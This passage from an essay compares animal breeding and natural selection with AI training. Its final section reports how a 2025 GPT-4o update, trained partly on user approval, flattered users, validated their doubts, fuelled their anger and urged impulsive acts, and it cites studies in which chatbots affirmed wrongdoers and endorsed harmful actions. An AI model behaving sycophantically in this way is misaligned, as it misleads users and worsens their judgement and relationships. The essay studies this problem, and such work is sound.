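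Housing can also harm legs in other ways. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* describes an experiment in which 20 to 60% of caged broilers had curled toes, compared with 12 to 13% of those in floor pens. So breeding does not explain every lame bird. But the old strains do show that a much slower-growing chicken is biologically possible, which premise 4 of the welfare reading requires. However, *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird bred to take 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms would need 27% more feed energy than a current fast-growing one.

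### Parents, and dairy cows

The broilers that people eat die before they are two months old, but their parents have to live long enough to breed. The parents carry the same genes for rapid growth, and *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* explains that growth and reproduction are negatively correlated. Farmers therefore ration the parents' feed, and have had to do so more severely as growth potential has increased. These birds have large appetites but spend much of their lives on short rations. Breeders selected for rapid growth in young birds with plenty of food, but the same trait causes trouble in adults that must stay lean enough to lay.

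Selection for milk yield caused a similar problem in dairy cattle. In Holsteins, the main commercial dairy breed, genes that increase milk yield tend to reduce fertility and raise the risk of mastitis, a painful infection of the udder. American breeders selected mainly for yield for much of the twentieth century, and their cows became less fertile. In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture began publishing a genetic rating for the fertility of each bull's daughters and added it to its main breeding index. The genetic decline in fertility then levelled off.

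Mastitis is better evidence about a cow's wellbeing than infertility, because an infertile cow is not necessarily suffering. Fertility shows how breeders have effectively changed what counts as fitness. Farmers provide the feed, medicine and semen, and decide whose calves to keep, so a cow with genes that would leave her fewer calves in the wild can have more descendants on a farm. This control over what counts as fitness makes breeding more like choosing a training objective, and breeders who disliked the result could change the objective again.

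### William Muir's hens

In laying hens, the usual breeding objective did not serve even the breeder's interests. Farmers want the whole cage to produce many eggs, but a breeder who selects the individual hens that lay the most may get birds that lay well partly by taking food from their neighbours or injuring them.

Suppose that four hens share a cage and that each would lay 200 eggs a year if all were peaceful. A gene for aggression makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year and each of her three cagemates lay 8 fewer. If one hen has the gene, she lays 210 eggs and the others lay 192 each. A breeder who ranks individual hens picks her, even though the cage's total has fallen from 800 eggs to 786. If four of her descendants with the gene share a cage, each lays 200 + 10 − 24 = 186 eggs.

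More generally, let a be the bearer's gain, b the loss to each cagemate and n the number of hens in the cage. If breeders put hens in cages at random and pick the best individual layers, they favour the gene whenever a > 0. If they pick the best cages, they favour it only when

a > (n − 1)b

The geneticist William Muir tried selecting hens by the cage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Since sisters share many genes, a good cage was likely to contain hens with similar genes for getting along, and breeding from the whole family passed those genes on. If he had caged unrelated hens together, differences between cages would have depended more on which hens had ended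 up in the same cage.

Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs laid per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237. Much of the extra output came from hens living longer, but the survivors also laid more often.

Muir kept an unselected control line in single-hen cages, so the experiment couldn't show how unselected hens would have fared in the shared cages by the sixth generation. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from better management. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, made a fairer comparison after seven generations. They put selected, control and commercial hens in both single cages and cages of twelve, and left all the birds' beaks intact, though farmers often trim them to limit the damage from pecking. Hester,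 Muir and colleagues (1996) describe the selected line as surviving better, producing more and losing fewer feathers in shared cages.

In AI alignment terms, individual egg output was a proxy that diverged from what the farmer wanted, and changing the unit of selection made it a better proxy. The hens benefited too, because egg output depends on survival, which Muir's criterion also counted directly. Farmers have a weaker incentive to reduce lameness in broilers, since a badly lame bird may still reach its target weight before slaughter. Kulveit and colleagues argue something similar about culture, that wellbeing can do fairly well under selection as long as the thing selected depends on it.

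The hens still lived in cages, and low mortality is only a rough measure of a good life. But the experiment showed that far less violent hens could be bred in only a few generations.

### Giving welfare a weight

Breeders who know about a harmful side effect can select against it directly by using a selection index, which scores each animal on several traits, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that growth and leg strength are measured in standard deviations from the flock average. Bird A scores +2 for growth and −1 for leg strength, and bird B scores +1 for both. A breeder who selects only for growth picks A, but one who gives each trait a weight of 1 picks B, because B's total is 2 and A's is 1.

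The same method gives the expected progress of a whole flock. Let G be a bird's genetic value for growth and L its genetic value for leg strength, with a correlation of −0.3 between them, so that genes for fast growth tend to come with weaker legs. The index is

I = G + wL

where w is the weight on legs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the breeder knows every bird's genetic values exactly and chooses parents that average one standard deviation above the flock on the index. The next generation's gain in each trait is then the trait's covariance with the index divided by the index's standard deviation:

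gain in growth = (1 − 0.3w) / √(1 + w² − 0.6w)

gain in leg strength = (w − 0.3) / √(1 + w² − 0.6w)

| Weight on legs (w) | Gain in growth | Gain in leg strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If the selection index gives no weight to legs, the flock gets lamer every generation, although nobody wants it to. A weight of 0.3 stops the decline and reduces progress in growth by less than 5%. Making legs improve as fast as growth reduces that progress by about 41%. Real breeders do worse because they have to estimate genetic values from imperfect records. They also have to know which traits to include, since an index for growth and legs would do nothing specific to protect the heart.

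Early poultry breeders had limited statistical tools and concentrated on traits that were valuable, easy to measure and strongly inherited. Current programmes measure many more traits. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* models a typical programme for laying hens, with separate traits for performance in single cages, group cages and practical farm conditions. The expected genetic changes include lower mortality, better feathering and more eggs. In WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, a breeder named van Sambeek describes testing every line in several kinds of housing. He says the main goal is still the most good eggs at the lowest cost, with a target of 500 eggs per hen in one laying cycle.

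It is harder to tell whether birds on farms are better off. *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens* found that 19% of birds in a Norwegian survey scored 3 or higher for lameness, compared with 27.6% of the British birds. But the Norwegian birds were about 29 days old, 11 days younger than the British ones, and Knowles and colleagues estimate that 11 days of age raises the average score by about half a point. Age could therefore explain much of the apparent improvement.

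*Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* found leg disorders in more than 10% of the broilers that died or that farmers put down on Danish farms. It found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production, although earlier studies had reported worse legs in fast-growing strains. The Danish figures cover only dead birds, so they are weak evidence of how many survivors were lame. Leg disorders could also make up the same share of deaths in two strains even if far more birds died in one.

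Good evidence shows that breeders can improve a welfare trait, at least mortality in hens, but the evidence that broilers' legs have improved on ordinary farms is weak. Breeders also have to weigh any correction against the other traits in the selection index, and someone has to be willing to pay for it.

### Is breeding the better comparison for AI?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training an AI system than natural selection is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. Breeding also allows deliberate shaping, and he thinks it supports "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

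Christiano imagines breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks the resulting people would quite likely have both traits, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might plausibly work until it produced people far more capable than anyone alive today. This is an argument against the inner reading, which takes humans' indifference to genetic fitness as evidence that training won't instil the intended goal. Human evolution is a different case because nobody was breeding humans to care about fitness, checking whether they did, or changing the conditions when they didn't.

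*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* develops the comparison with dogs, which people bred partly to get on with humans. It reports that dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and that many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. One caveat in the essay is that friendliness might not be enough in a much more powerful animal, because a superintelligent dog might replace people with owners it liked even better.

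Sceptics reply that selection controls only the traits the selector measures, in the conditions where the selector measures them. Breeders who selected bulldogs and pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. An AI system might have many more ways to go wrong than a dog, because a breeder starts with a familiar animal and changes it gradually.

Evidence from broilers supports the sceptics about unmeasured traits. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes much of the risk of ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, to muscles that have outgrown the heart and lungs that supply their oxygen. It cites a comparison of two strains in which the one that gained more weight had more deaths from ascites. Thin air makes the mismatch more dangerous, so a bird that does well near sea level may do badly at high altitude. However, *The Impact of Cardiovascular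 Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* notes that rapid growth does not inevitably cause the heart or circulation to fail.

There is also some direct evidence that breeding gains shrink under new conditions but do not disappear. In the modelled programme for laying hens, the expected gain for one measure of laying is 0.389 in single cages, 0.215 in group cages and 0.174 on practical farms. Muir's results are consistent with this, since the selection worked in the kind of shared cage where it took place, and breeding good individual layers had not guaranteed good cagemates.

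On the traits that breeders pursue, the record favours Christiano's claim that deliberate selection can work well within a familiar range. Muir selected for hens that could live and lay together, and got them. Broilers' leg problems don't refute the claim, because for most of the period breeders were selecting for growth, which they got, rather than for healthy legs. Such side effects do give AI developers reason to test for much more than the trait they are trying to produce.

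Christiano's prediction about abilities far beyond the human range is much harder to test with animals, because no breeder has worked with an animal that understood the breeding programme and could behave well just to be chosen as a parent. Muir and Knowles and colleagues could also observe the harm directly, by counting dead hens and watching chickens limp.

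## What observation of wild animals and of people shows

Over the past few decades, field biologists have become good at counting deaths among wild animals, but they have rarely measured how the animals felt before they died. People can answer questions about how their lives are going, but few now live in conditions similar to those in which human feelings evolved. Anyone testing premise 4 of the welfare reading, that the gap is large in real animals and people, therefore has good data on births and deaths but much worse data on feelings.

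### How many die young

Elephants have few young compared with most animals, and a large share of them survive. *The reproductive advantages of a long life* (Lee, Fishlock et al., 2016) uses four decades of records on 834 female African elephants at Amboseli in Kenya. A female has her first calf at about 14 and another roughly every five years, so one that lives to 50 might have seven. About 20% of first-born calves die within a year, compared with 14% of later ones, and drought raises the risk for both. Even so, 40% of the females born at Amboseli live to age 40.

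A common frog lays about 1,100 eggs in a clutch. In one pond in 2013, according to *Matriline effects on metamorphic traits in a natural system*, only 3.8% of the eggs became froglets, or about 42 from each clutch, and those still had to survive to breeding age.

Atlantic cod are near the other end. *Youth in the study of comparative physiology* (Hill, Sleboda and Millar, 2020) describes two studies of cod larvae. Half of the hatchlings died within about five days in a Norwegian fjord and within about ten days in the open Atlantic. Fewer than one hatchling in a million survives the several years it takes to mature.

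Hill and colleagues looked for similar data on 17 groups of animals, from small mammals to molluscs. In almost every species, more than half of the young died before they were old enough to breed, even in species that biologists had thought were safe in infancy. Part of the reason is that in a stable population, each breeding pair has on average only two offspring that go on to breed, however many it produces. The rest die before breeding or never find a mate.

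### From early death to suffering

In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposed a new field to study whether animals' lives are good or bad for them. He argued that most animals starve or are eaten before they can mate, and that it is "difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life". If so, most animals capable of feeling experience more suffering than enjoyment.

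Ng gives too little support for inferring that animals that die early have bad lives. An egg that never hatches presumably doesn't suffer. A five-day-old cod larva may not feel anything, and if it does, it has had little time to suffer. Failing to breed isn't bad in itself either. *"Feelings and Fitness" Not "Feelings or Fitness"* points out that an animal can fail to reproduce without any particular unpleasant experience, and can survive for a long time in a chronically unpleasant state.

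Ng uses a simple example to show that selection can favour the animal whose young have lower total wellbeing. One animal has ten young, of which three survive to breed. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and an early death is worth −1, the total for the family is 3 × 2 − 7 = −1. A rival has only five young, of which two survive, so its total is 2 × 2 − 3 = +1. Selection favours the first animal because it leaves more descendants, but a benevolent designer would choose the second.

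The welfare values are invented, but the example doesn't depend on any theory about how selection shapes feelings. Fitness and wellbeing can diverge simply because selection sets the number of young. Michelle Graham, a researcher on wild animal welfare, makes a related comparison in *How Evolution Can Help Us Understand Wild Animal Welfare* between a rat that has many young, of which one survives, and an elephant that has a single calf, which survives. She notes that the two have equal fitness, but many young rats had to die.

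There is some evidence that having fewer young makes life better for those that are born. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* cites studies in which wildlife contraceptives improved survival or body condition in horses, rabbits and white-tailed deer, probably by reducing competition for food. These studies measured health, so any benefit to the animals' feelings is an inference.

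### Ng's model, and the mistake in it

Ng also tried to derive mathematically that suffering predominates. The economists' models of happiness left open how bad the worst feelings are, which Ng settled by assuming that all feelings, good or bad, use energy and tissue. A neutral state therefore uses the least, and selection favours any other state only if it improves behaviour.

In the model, an animal either breeds and gets an amount of enjoyment E, or fails and gets an amount of suffering S. For every success there are n failures. The gap between the two outcomes, E + S, is what motivates the animal to try, so selection makes that gap as large as it can with limited resources. Let C_E be the cost of the enjoyment and C_S the cost of the suffering in each animal that fails. The problem is then to maximise

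E(C_E) + S(C_S), with C_E + nC_S fixed

Suffering is expensive here because n animals have to bear its cost. At the best allocation,

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. An extra unit spent on suffering has to produce n times as much feeling as a unit spent on enjoyment, since it must be spent n times over.

Ng assumed that equal amounts of enjoyment and suffering take the same resources to produce, and that each further unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before. He concluded from a graph that the total suffering of the failures, nS, must then exceed the enjoyment of the one success. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

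That does not follow, because *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* (Groff and Ng, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the amount of feeling is the cost raised to the power 3/4. This function is concave, but with it the equation above gives E = n³S, far more than nS. The table applies the same equation to three concave functions, assuming ten failures for each success and using one failure's suffering as the unit.

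| Feeling produced at cost C | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| C to the power 1/4 | 2.2 | 10 |
| C to the power 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| C to the power 3/4 | 1,000 | 10 |

Whether suffering predominates depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Groff and Ng show that suffering is sure to predominate if the square of the function is also concave, as it is in the first row but not the third. Nobody has measured the resources a brain uses to produce a given amount of pain, let alone the shape of the curve relating the two.

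Groff and Ng think a logarithmic curve is the most plausible, because people's perception of differences in length, for example, follows one. Even with this curve, whether enjoyment exceeds suffering depends on how much the average animal has to spend. Suppose that feeling equals ln(C + 1), that there are again ten failures per success, and that the average animal has 1 unit to spend. The successful animal's enjoyment is then 2.4 and each failure's suffering is a little under 0.1, for a total of about 1, so enjoyment is greater. With 3 units per animal, enjoyment is 3.1 and the failures' total suffering is 7.9. With less than about 0.8 units, the best design includes no suffering at all.

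If a bigger budget means more intense experience, animals that feel more deeply may have a worse balance of enjoyment and suffering. Groff and Ng suggest this reading but also question it, since a larger brain may need more resources to produce the same feeling. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer*, Groff later warned against relying on either version of the model, saying that both are likely to be deeply flawed and that suffering may well predominate anyway.

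The correction removes an argument that many writers on wild animals had treated as proof. It weakens the welfare reading less, because that reading never required suffering to outweigh enjoyment. A species could enjoy slightly more than it suffers and still live much worse than a benevolent designer would have allowed.

### Would selection economise on useless suffering?

Even after the correction, the model still implies that as failure becomes more common, each failure involves less suffering relative to the enjoyment of success. This is because suffering uses biological resources, and the same signal would otherwise use them in thousands of doomed animals. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. It is now known as the evening out argument, a name Lukas Gloor gave it in a critical essay. Gloor compares suffering to an alarm, which can be very loud if it rarely sounds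 but not if it sounds all the time.

Groff and Ng say that observation seems to support the trade-off, since animals with huge numbers of young tend to live short lives. This is weak support, because a short life limits how long an animal can suffer but doesn't indicate that the suffering is mild.

Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, accepts that the argument might work for mayflies. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and has to mate in that time, so it would gain little from protecting an injured leg. Baby sea turtles also die in enormous numbers, but a turtle that survives may live another 50 to 80 years and will need its limbs throughout. Gloor therefore sees no reason why a hatchling should suffer less when a bird eats it. On this view, how useful pain would be to an animal that survives matters much more than its chance of dying young.

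A defender could reply that selection might delay the capacity for pain until the dangerous stage was over. Browning and Veit (2023) suggest something similar in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*. They argue that a complex brain needs a lot of energy, and that feeling pain early brings little advantage if chance determines which of the young die. The reply seems more plausible for cod than for turtles. A cod larva is tiny and will change a great deal before it matures, whereas a turtle hatches able to crawl down a beach and swim, and pain could presumably be of some use to it as it does so.

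Gloor's other main objection is that the argument treats every feeling as a way of learning. The pain of an injury may teach an animal to avoid the same injury later, which is of little use if the injury is unavoidable. Hunger, however, makes the animal look for food now. If hunger faded because it was common, the animal would stop looking and starve. The same applies to thirst, cold and the watchfulness of animals that live among predators. Groff and Ng had already conceded that their model would be less informative if feelings evolved mainly to direct attention.

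Gloor also argues that such background states should tend to be unpleasant, because there are many more ways for something to be wrong with an animal than for everything to be right. This is less convincing, because the number of ways to be too cold, too hot, hungry or thirsty doesn't determine how long an animal spends in those conditions. An animal that is good at correcting problems may be comfortable for most of the day.

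Some suffering has no function. An animal can do nothing about a worm in its gut, and the worm benefits if its host stays alive, so the discomfort may go on for a long time. Old animals get arthritis after they have had most of their young, when selection has little power to prevent it. Gloor notes that chronic bliss is less common than chronic pain. An animal in constant pain can often still breed, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

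Evolution also works by small changes to existing bodies. The human spine, inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs, causes a lot of back pain, and feelings may have similar inherited flaws. Finally, the environment keeps changing, and Gloor expects most changes to make life worse for animals adapted to the old conditions. None of these objections shows that suffering predominates. Gloor concludes that people should either remain uncertain or study the lives of particular animals.

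### Darwin's case for pleasure

In the autobiographical chapter *My Religious Belief*, Darwin writes that happiness "decidedly prevails" among creatures that can feel, though he admits that this would be hard to prove. He argues from natural selection that if the members of a species usually suffered to an extreme degree, they would neglect to breed.

Darwin argued that pain is good at making an animal guard against sudden danger, but if it goes on for long it "causes depression and lessens the power of action". Pleasure can continue without this effect and makes an animal more active. Animals should therefore have evolved to be guided ordinarily by pleasure, and by pain in emergencies. His examples of such pleasures are daily meals, exertion, company and the love of one's family.

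Gloor and Darwin use the same kind of reasoning but make opposite predictions, since Darwin thinks lasting misery would stop an animal from acting and Gloor thinks lasting bliss would. Both may be right about the extremes, which would leave a wide range in between where selection does not strongly favour any particular level of wellbeing. Darwin's claim about depression also describes animals as they are, and a species might have evolved in which constant discomfort spurred its members to act. The simulated agents that did best with a constant penalty behaved rather like that.

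We learn little from either consideration about animals that die young. Darwin's argument is strongest for a healthy adult that has to eat, mate and look after its young for years. A species can flourish as long as a few of its members are vigorous enough to breed, whatever happens to the others. Darwin himself thought that the suffering of "millions of the lower animals" counted strongly against belief in a benevolent creator.

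### How bad are short lives and violent deaths?

Browning and Veit revive the optimistic view with modern evidence. Most predators kill quickly, because live prey may escape. Some victims may also feel little. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only afterwards. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Pain would hinder an escape, so it makes sense for selection to suppress it during an attack and let it return later, when the animal needs to rest a wound.

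This qualifies the earlier point that selection does nothing to ease a gazelle's death. If numbness helps gazelles escape, those that are killed may be numb too, as a side effect. But the evidence is far from showing that such numbness is typical. Some people who survived attacks reported extreme pain and terror, and hyenas and wild dogs often eat their prey alive.

Browning and Veit also doubt that prey animals live in constant fear. Predators change where animals feed and how much they breed, but an animal can be cautious without being frightened. Chronic stress weakens the immune system, so there is selection pressure to limit it. They add that writers on wild animal suffering tend to list the hardships and leave out the pleasures that go with them, such as eating when hungry or warming up in a den. Animals also play, explore, court and groom one another, and songbirds seem to get pleasure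 from singing.

Browning and Veit use a calculation about cod to show that a huge number of early deaths need not outweigh a few good lives. Starting from figures by the philosopher Oscar Horta, they assume that a cod produces two million eggs, of which a tenth hatch, and that each hatchling is a tenth as sentient as an adult and suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That adds up to 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, of adult suffering. Two offspring survive and live for 16 years each. Even if the early suffering has the maximum intensity (100 out of 100) and the survivors' lives are barely positive (0.1 out of 100), Browning and Veit find that pleasure outweighs suffering by more than eight to one.

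On those figures the ratio is in fact about five to one: 2 × 5,840 days × 0.1 is 1,168, and 2.3 days × 100 is about 231. More importantly, the result depends heavily on the assumption that each hatchling suffers for ten seconds. At about 50 seconds, the two sides are equal. At an hour, which is a short time for an animal starving to death, suffering is greater by about 70 to one. Half of all cod hatchlings live for at least several days, and nobody knows what they feel in that time, if anything. Browning and Veit would largely agree, since they mainly call for better measurement and offer the sum to show how easily intuitions can go the other way.

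### Children and happiness

People are easier to study because they can report how they feel. On the whole, parents aren't clearly happier than people without children, though they should be if selection had tied happiness closely to reproduction. Deaton and Stone (2014), in *Evaluative and hedonic wellbeing among those with and without children at home*, used interviews with about 1.8 million Americans. After allowing for differences in circumstances such as income and marriage, they found that adults with children at home rated their lives about as highly as other adults did. Day to day, parents reported both more joy and more stress.

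Margolis and Myrskylä (2011), in *A Global Perspective on Happiness and Fertility*, analysed survey answers from about 200,000 people in 86 countries. Among young adults, those with more children tended to be less happy. The difference faded in middle adulthood, and after 40 those with more children tended to be happier. Young parents fared relatively better in countries where the state gave families a lot of support, and the advantage in later life was greatest in countries where old people depended on their children.

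*Parenthood and Happiness* (Glass, Simon and Andersson, 2016) compared 22 wealthy countries and found that parents were less happy than non-parents by the widest margin in the United States. Policies such as paid leave and help with the cost of childcare largely explained the differences between countries. Much of what makes parenthood hard therefore seems to be a shortage of time and money, which governments can change and which is weak evidence of what evolution built into parents.

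Comparisons between parents and other people have a further problem, because people who become parents may already have been different. Cetre, Clark and Senik (2016), in *Happy People Have Children*, found that happier people were more likely to go on to have children. Parr (2010) found the same in Australia, in *Satisfaction with life as an antecedent of fertility: Partner + Happiness = Children?* One possible reason, suggested by that title, is that someone in a good relationship is likely both to be happy and to have a child. These findings are some evidence that wellbeing and fitness are still correlated in modern societies, though they don't show that happiness causes people to have children.

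Studies that follow the same people over time avoid some of these difficulties. In *Happiness: Before and After the Kids* (2014), Myrskylä and Margolis used long-running surveys in Britain and Germany. Parents' happiness rose around a first birth and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. A third child brought no comparable rise.

A temporary rise is about what the economists' models would predict, but we would also expect one if babies delight their parents at first and then deprive them of sleep. Selection could lead people to have and raise children without making parenthood satisfying overall. For most of human history, a desire for sex and a strong attachment to the baby once it was born would have been enough.

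### Getting used to good and bad events

Marriage shows a similar pattern. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years. On average, people who married became slightly more satisfied with their lives, then drifted back towards their earlier level. But people varied widely, and some were still much more satisfied years later while others had become less satisfied than before.

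People do not fully adapt to every misfortune. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas studied 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled during surveys that had already followed them for years. Their satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, with the largest drops among the most severely disabled, and recovered very little afterwards. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to about the bottom sixth.

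These two studies suggest that people adapt more fully to marriage than to disability. If happiness simply tracked a moving reference point, people should eventually adapt to both. A benevolent designer would want people to recover from misfortune and keep enjoying good fortune, but the pattern is closer to the reverse. However, the studies cover only two events, and widowed people in the German survey did recover much of their satisfaction over several years. A disability may also bring continuing pain or loss of income, which would be harder to adapt to.

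All of these surveys ask people to rate their lives on a scale, rather than to report how they feel from hour to hour. Someone who has been married for five years may give the same rating as before the wedding because the pleasure has worn off, or because they now expect more of a life that rates 8 out of 10. The rating doesn't distinguish these two cases, though only the first would be a loss of felt wellbeing.

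### What falling birth rates show

Birth rates have fallen in most of the world. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global average at a little over two children per woman, compared with about five in the 1960s. Without migration, a country with low child mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its population stable. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and then rose slightly, and Finland's was about 1.25 in 2024.

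Finland also came first in the *World Happiness Report* every year from 2018 to 2025, with an average life rating of about 7.7 out of 10. So a population can be among the most satisfied in the world while having far too few children to replace itself. But low fertility doesn't guarantee satisfaction. South Koreans rate their lives well below Finns, and Israel has ranked near the top with almost three children per woman. In many of the countries with the highest birth rates, people are poor and rate their lives low, probably more because of poverty than because of having many children.

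These figures establish that, under present conditions, people can have high wellbeing and few children. They are much weaker evidence for the welfare reading, which is true only if selection made people less happy than they could have been. Finns can have few children and be highly satisfied because of contraception, low child mortality, pensions and wealth, none of which existed when human feelings evolved. Foragers might have ended up with much the same number of children whether they wanted few or many.

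If anything, childless people who are satisfied with their lives are doing well because selection has not had time to act on them, as Bostrom argued about modern life in general. Whether their existence means that evolution failed to instil fitness as a goal is a separate question, which concerns the inner reading.

### How large the gap looks

The case that fitness and wellbeing overlap is strongest for long-lived, social animals that reach adulthood, including people, because health, safety and companionship both help them breed and feel good. Browning and Veit expect fitness and welfare to go together most of the time, since selection would not otherwise preserve feelings that take energy and resources to produce. That argument explains why feelings track success and failure, but it does not imply that successes outnumber failures or that failures hurt no more than necessary.

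van Rooijen (2014), in *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being*, goes further and claims that natural selection increases wellbeing in the long run by fitting animals more closely to their surroundings. His main evidence is that wild animals don't seem to show the repetitive pacing and similar behaviour common in close confinement. This suggests that most of them are better off than animals in bad cages, which is a low standard. He also allows that a fitter animal may have a worse life, for instance because it has to work harder to feed more young.

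The gap between fitness and wellbeing could be enormous among animals that die young, which are the majority in almost every species. A designer who cared about them would surely not have made a million cod for each one that grows up. But the gap is enormous only if very young animals can feel, and the species with the most early deaths are also those whose young are least likely to. Young mammals are more likely to feel, and far fewer of them die, but the number is still large. About one in seven elephant calves in Amboseli dies in its first year, even excluding first-borns.

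The surveys of people suggest a moderate gap at most between evolutionary fitness and wellbeing. Many people report good lives, they recover from some misfortunes, and having children lowers their satisfaction only slightly on average. But the pleasure of getting something they badly wanted partly fades, and some kinds of suffering last for years without helping anyone survive or reproduce.

Biologists can say to within a few days when half of a generation of cod has died, but they have no comparable measure of feelings, even for an elephant that people have watched all its life. Researchers can test what an animal will work for, measure its stress hormones or look for signs of play, but linking any of these to how the animal feels requires further argument. None of these methods yet gives a total for a whole life to compare with the animal's number of descendants.

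## What happens when AI systems are trained on an imperfect measure

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a flawed measure based partly on users' approval, when it wanted something closer to their benefit. Broiler breeders could see their chickens limping, but OpenAI's tests before release gave little sign of a problem. The gap between approval and benefit is probably the closest parallel in AI to the gap between fitness and wellbeing, although the wellbeing at stake is the users', not the trained system's.

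### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, partly by trial and error, using several reward signals to score its answers. Some signals were for being correct, helpful or safe, and another was for following the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. An update released on 24 and 25 April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

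The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to the model's memory of earlier conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The company initially believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

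The weights on the signals matter in the same way as the weights in a breeder's selection index. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true whenever w is above one third. A developer who raised w from 0.3 to 0.4 would reverse which answer training favours without having decided to reward flattery.

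The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

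By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give experts' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

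In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but people can be satisfied with a flatterer for years.

The failure looks mostly outer. One test is whether the unwanted behaviour earned more reward than the wanted behaviour would have. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so a model that pursued its reward perfectly would still have flattered people to some extent. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI's intention was also on record. However, OpenAI's accounts don't directly compare the scores that flattering and candid answers received.

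Other research on sycophancy has had similar difficulty identifying the cause. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on those predictions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both made sycophancy worse. It traces the problem to a bias in people's comparisons, which the reward model learns and the chatbot then amplifies. That would be an outer failure, which optimising the same reward more faithfully would not fix.

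### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied some of the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They tested 11 chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In March 2026 the journal *Science* published a later version with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total.

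The chatbots read 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the chatbots affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, some of which involved deception or breaking the law.

In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

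| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got non-sycophantic ones. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which are the closest to ordinary use. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more, but sycophancy affected their judgement about as much as it affected the other participants'.

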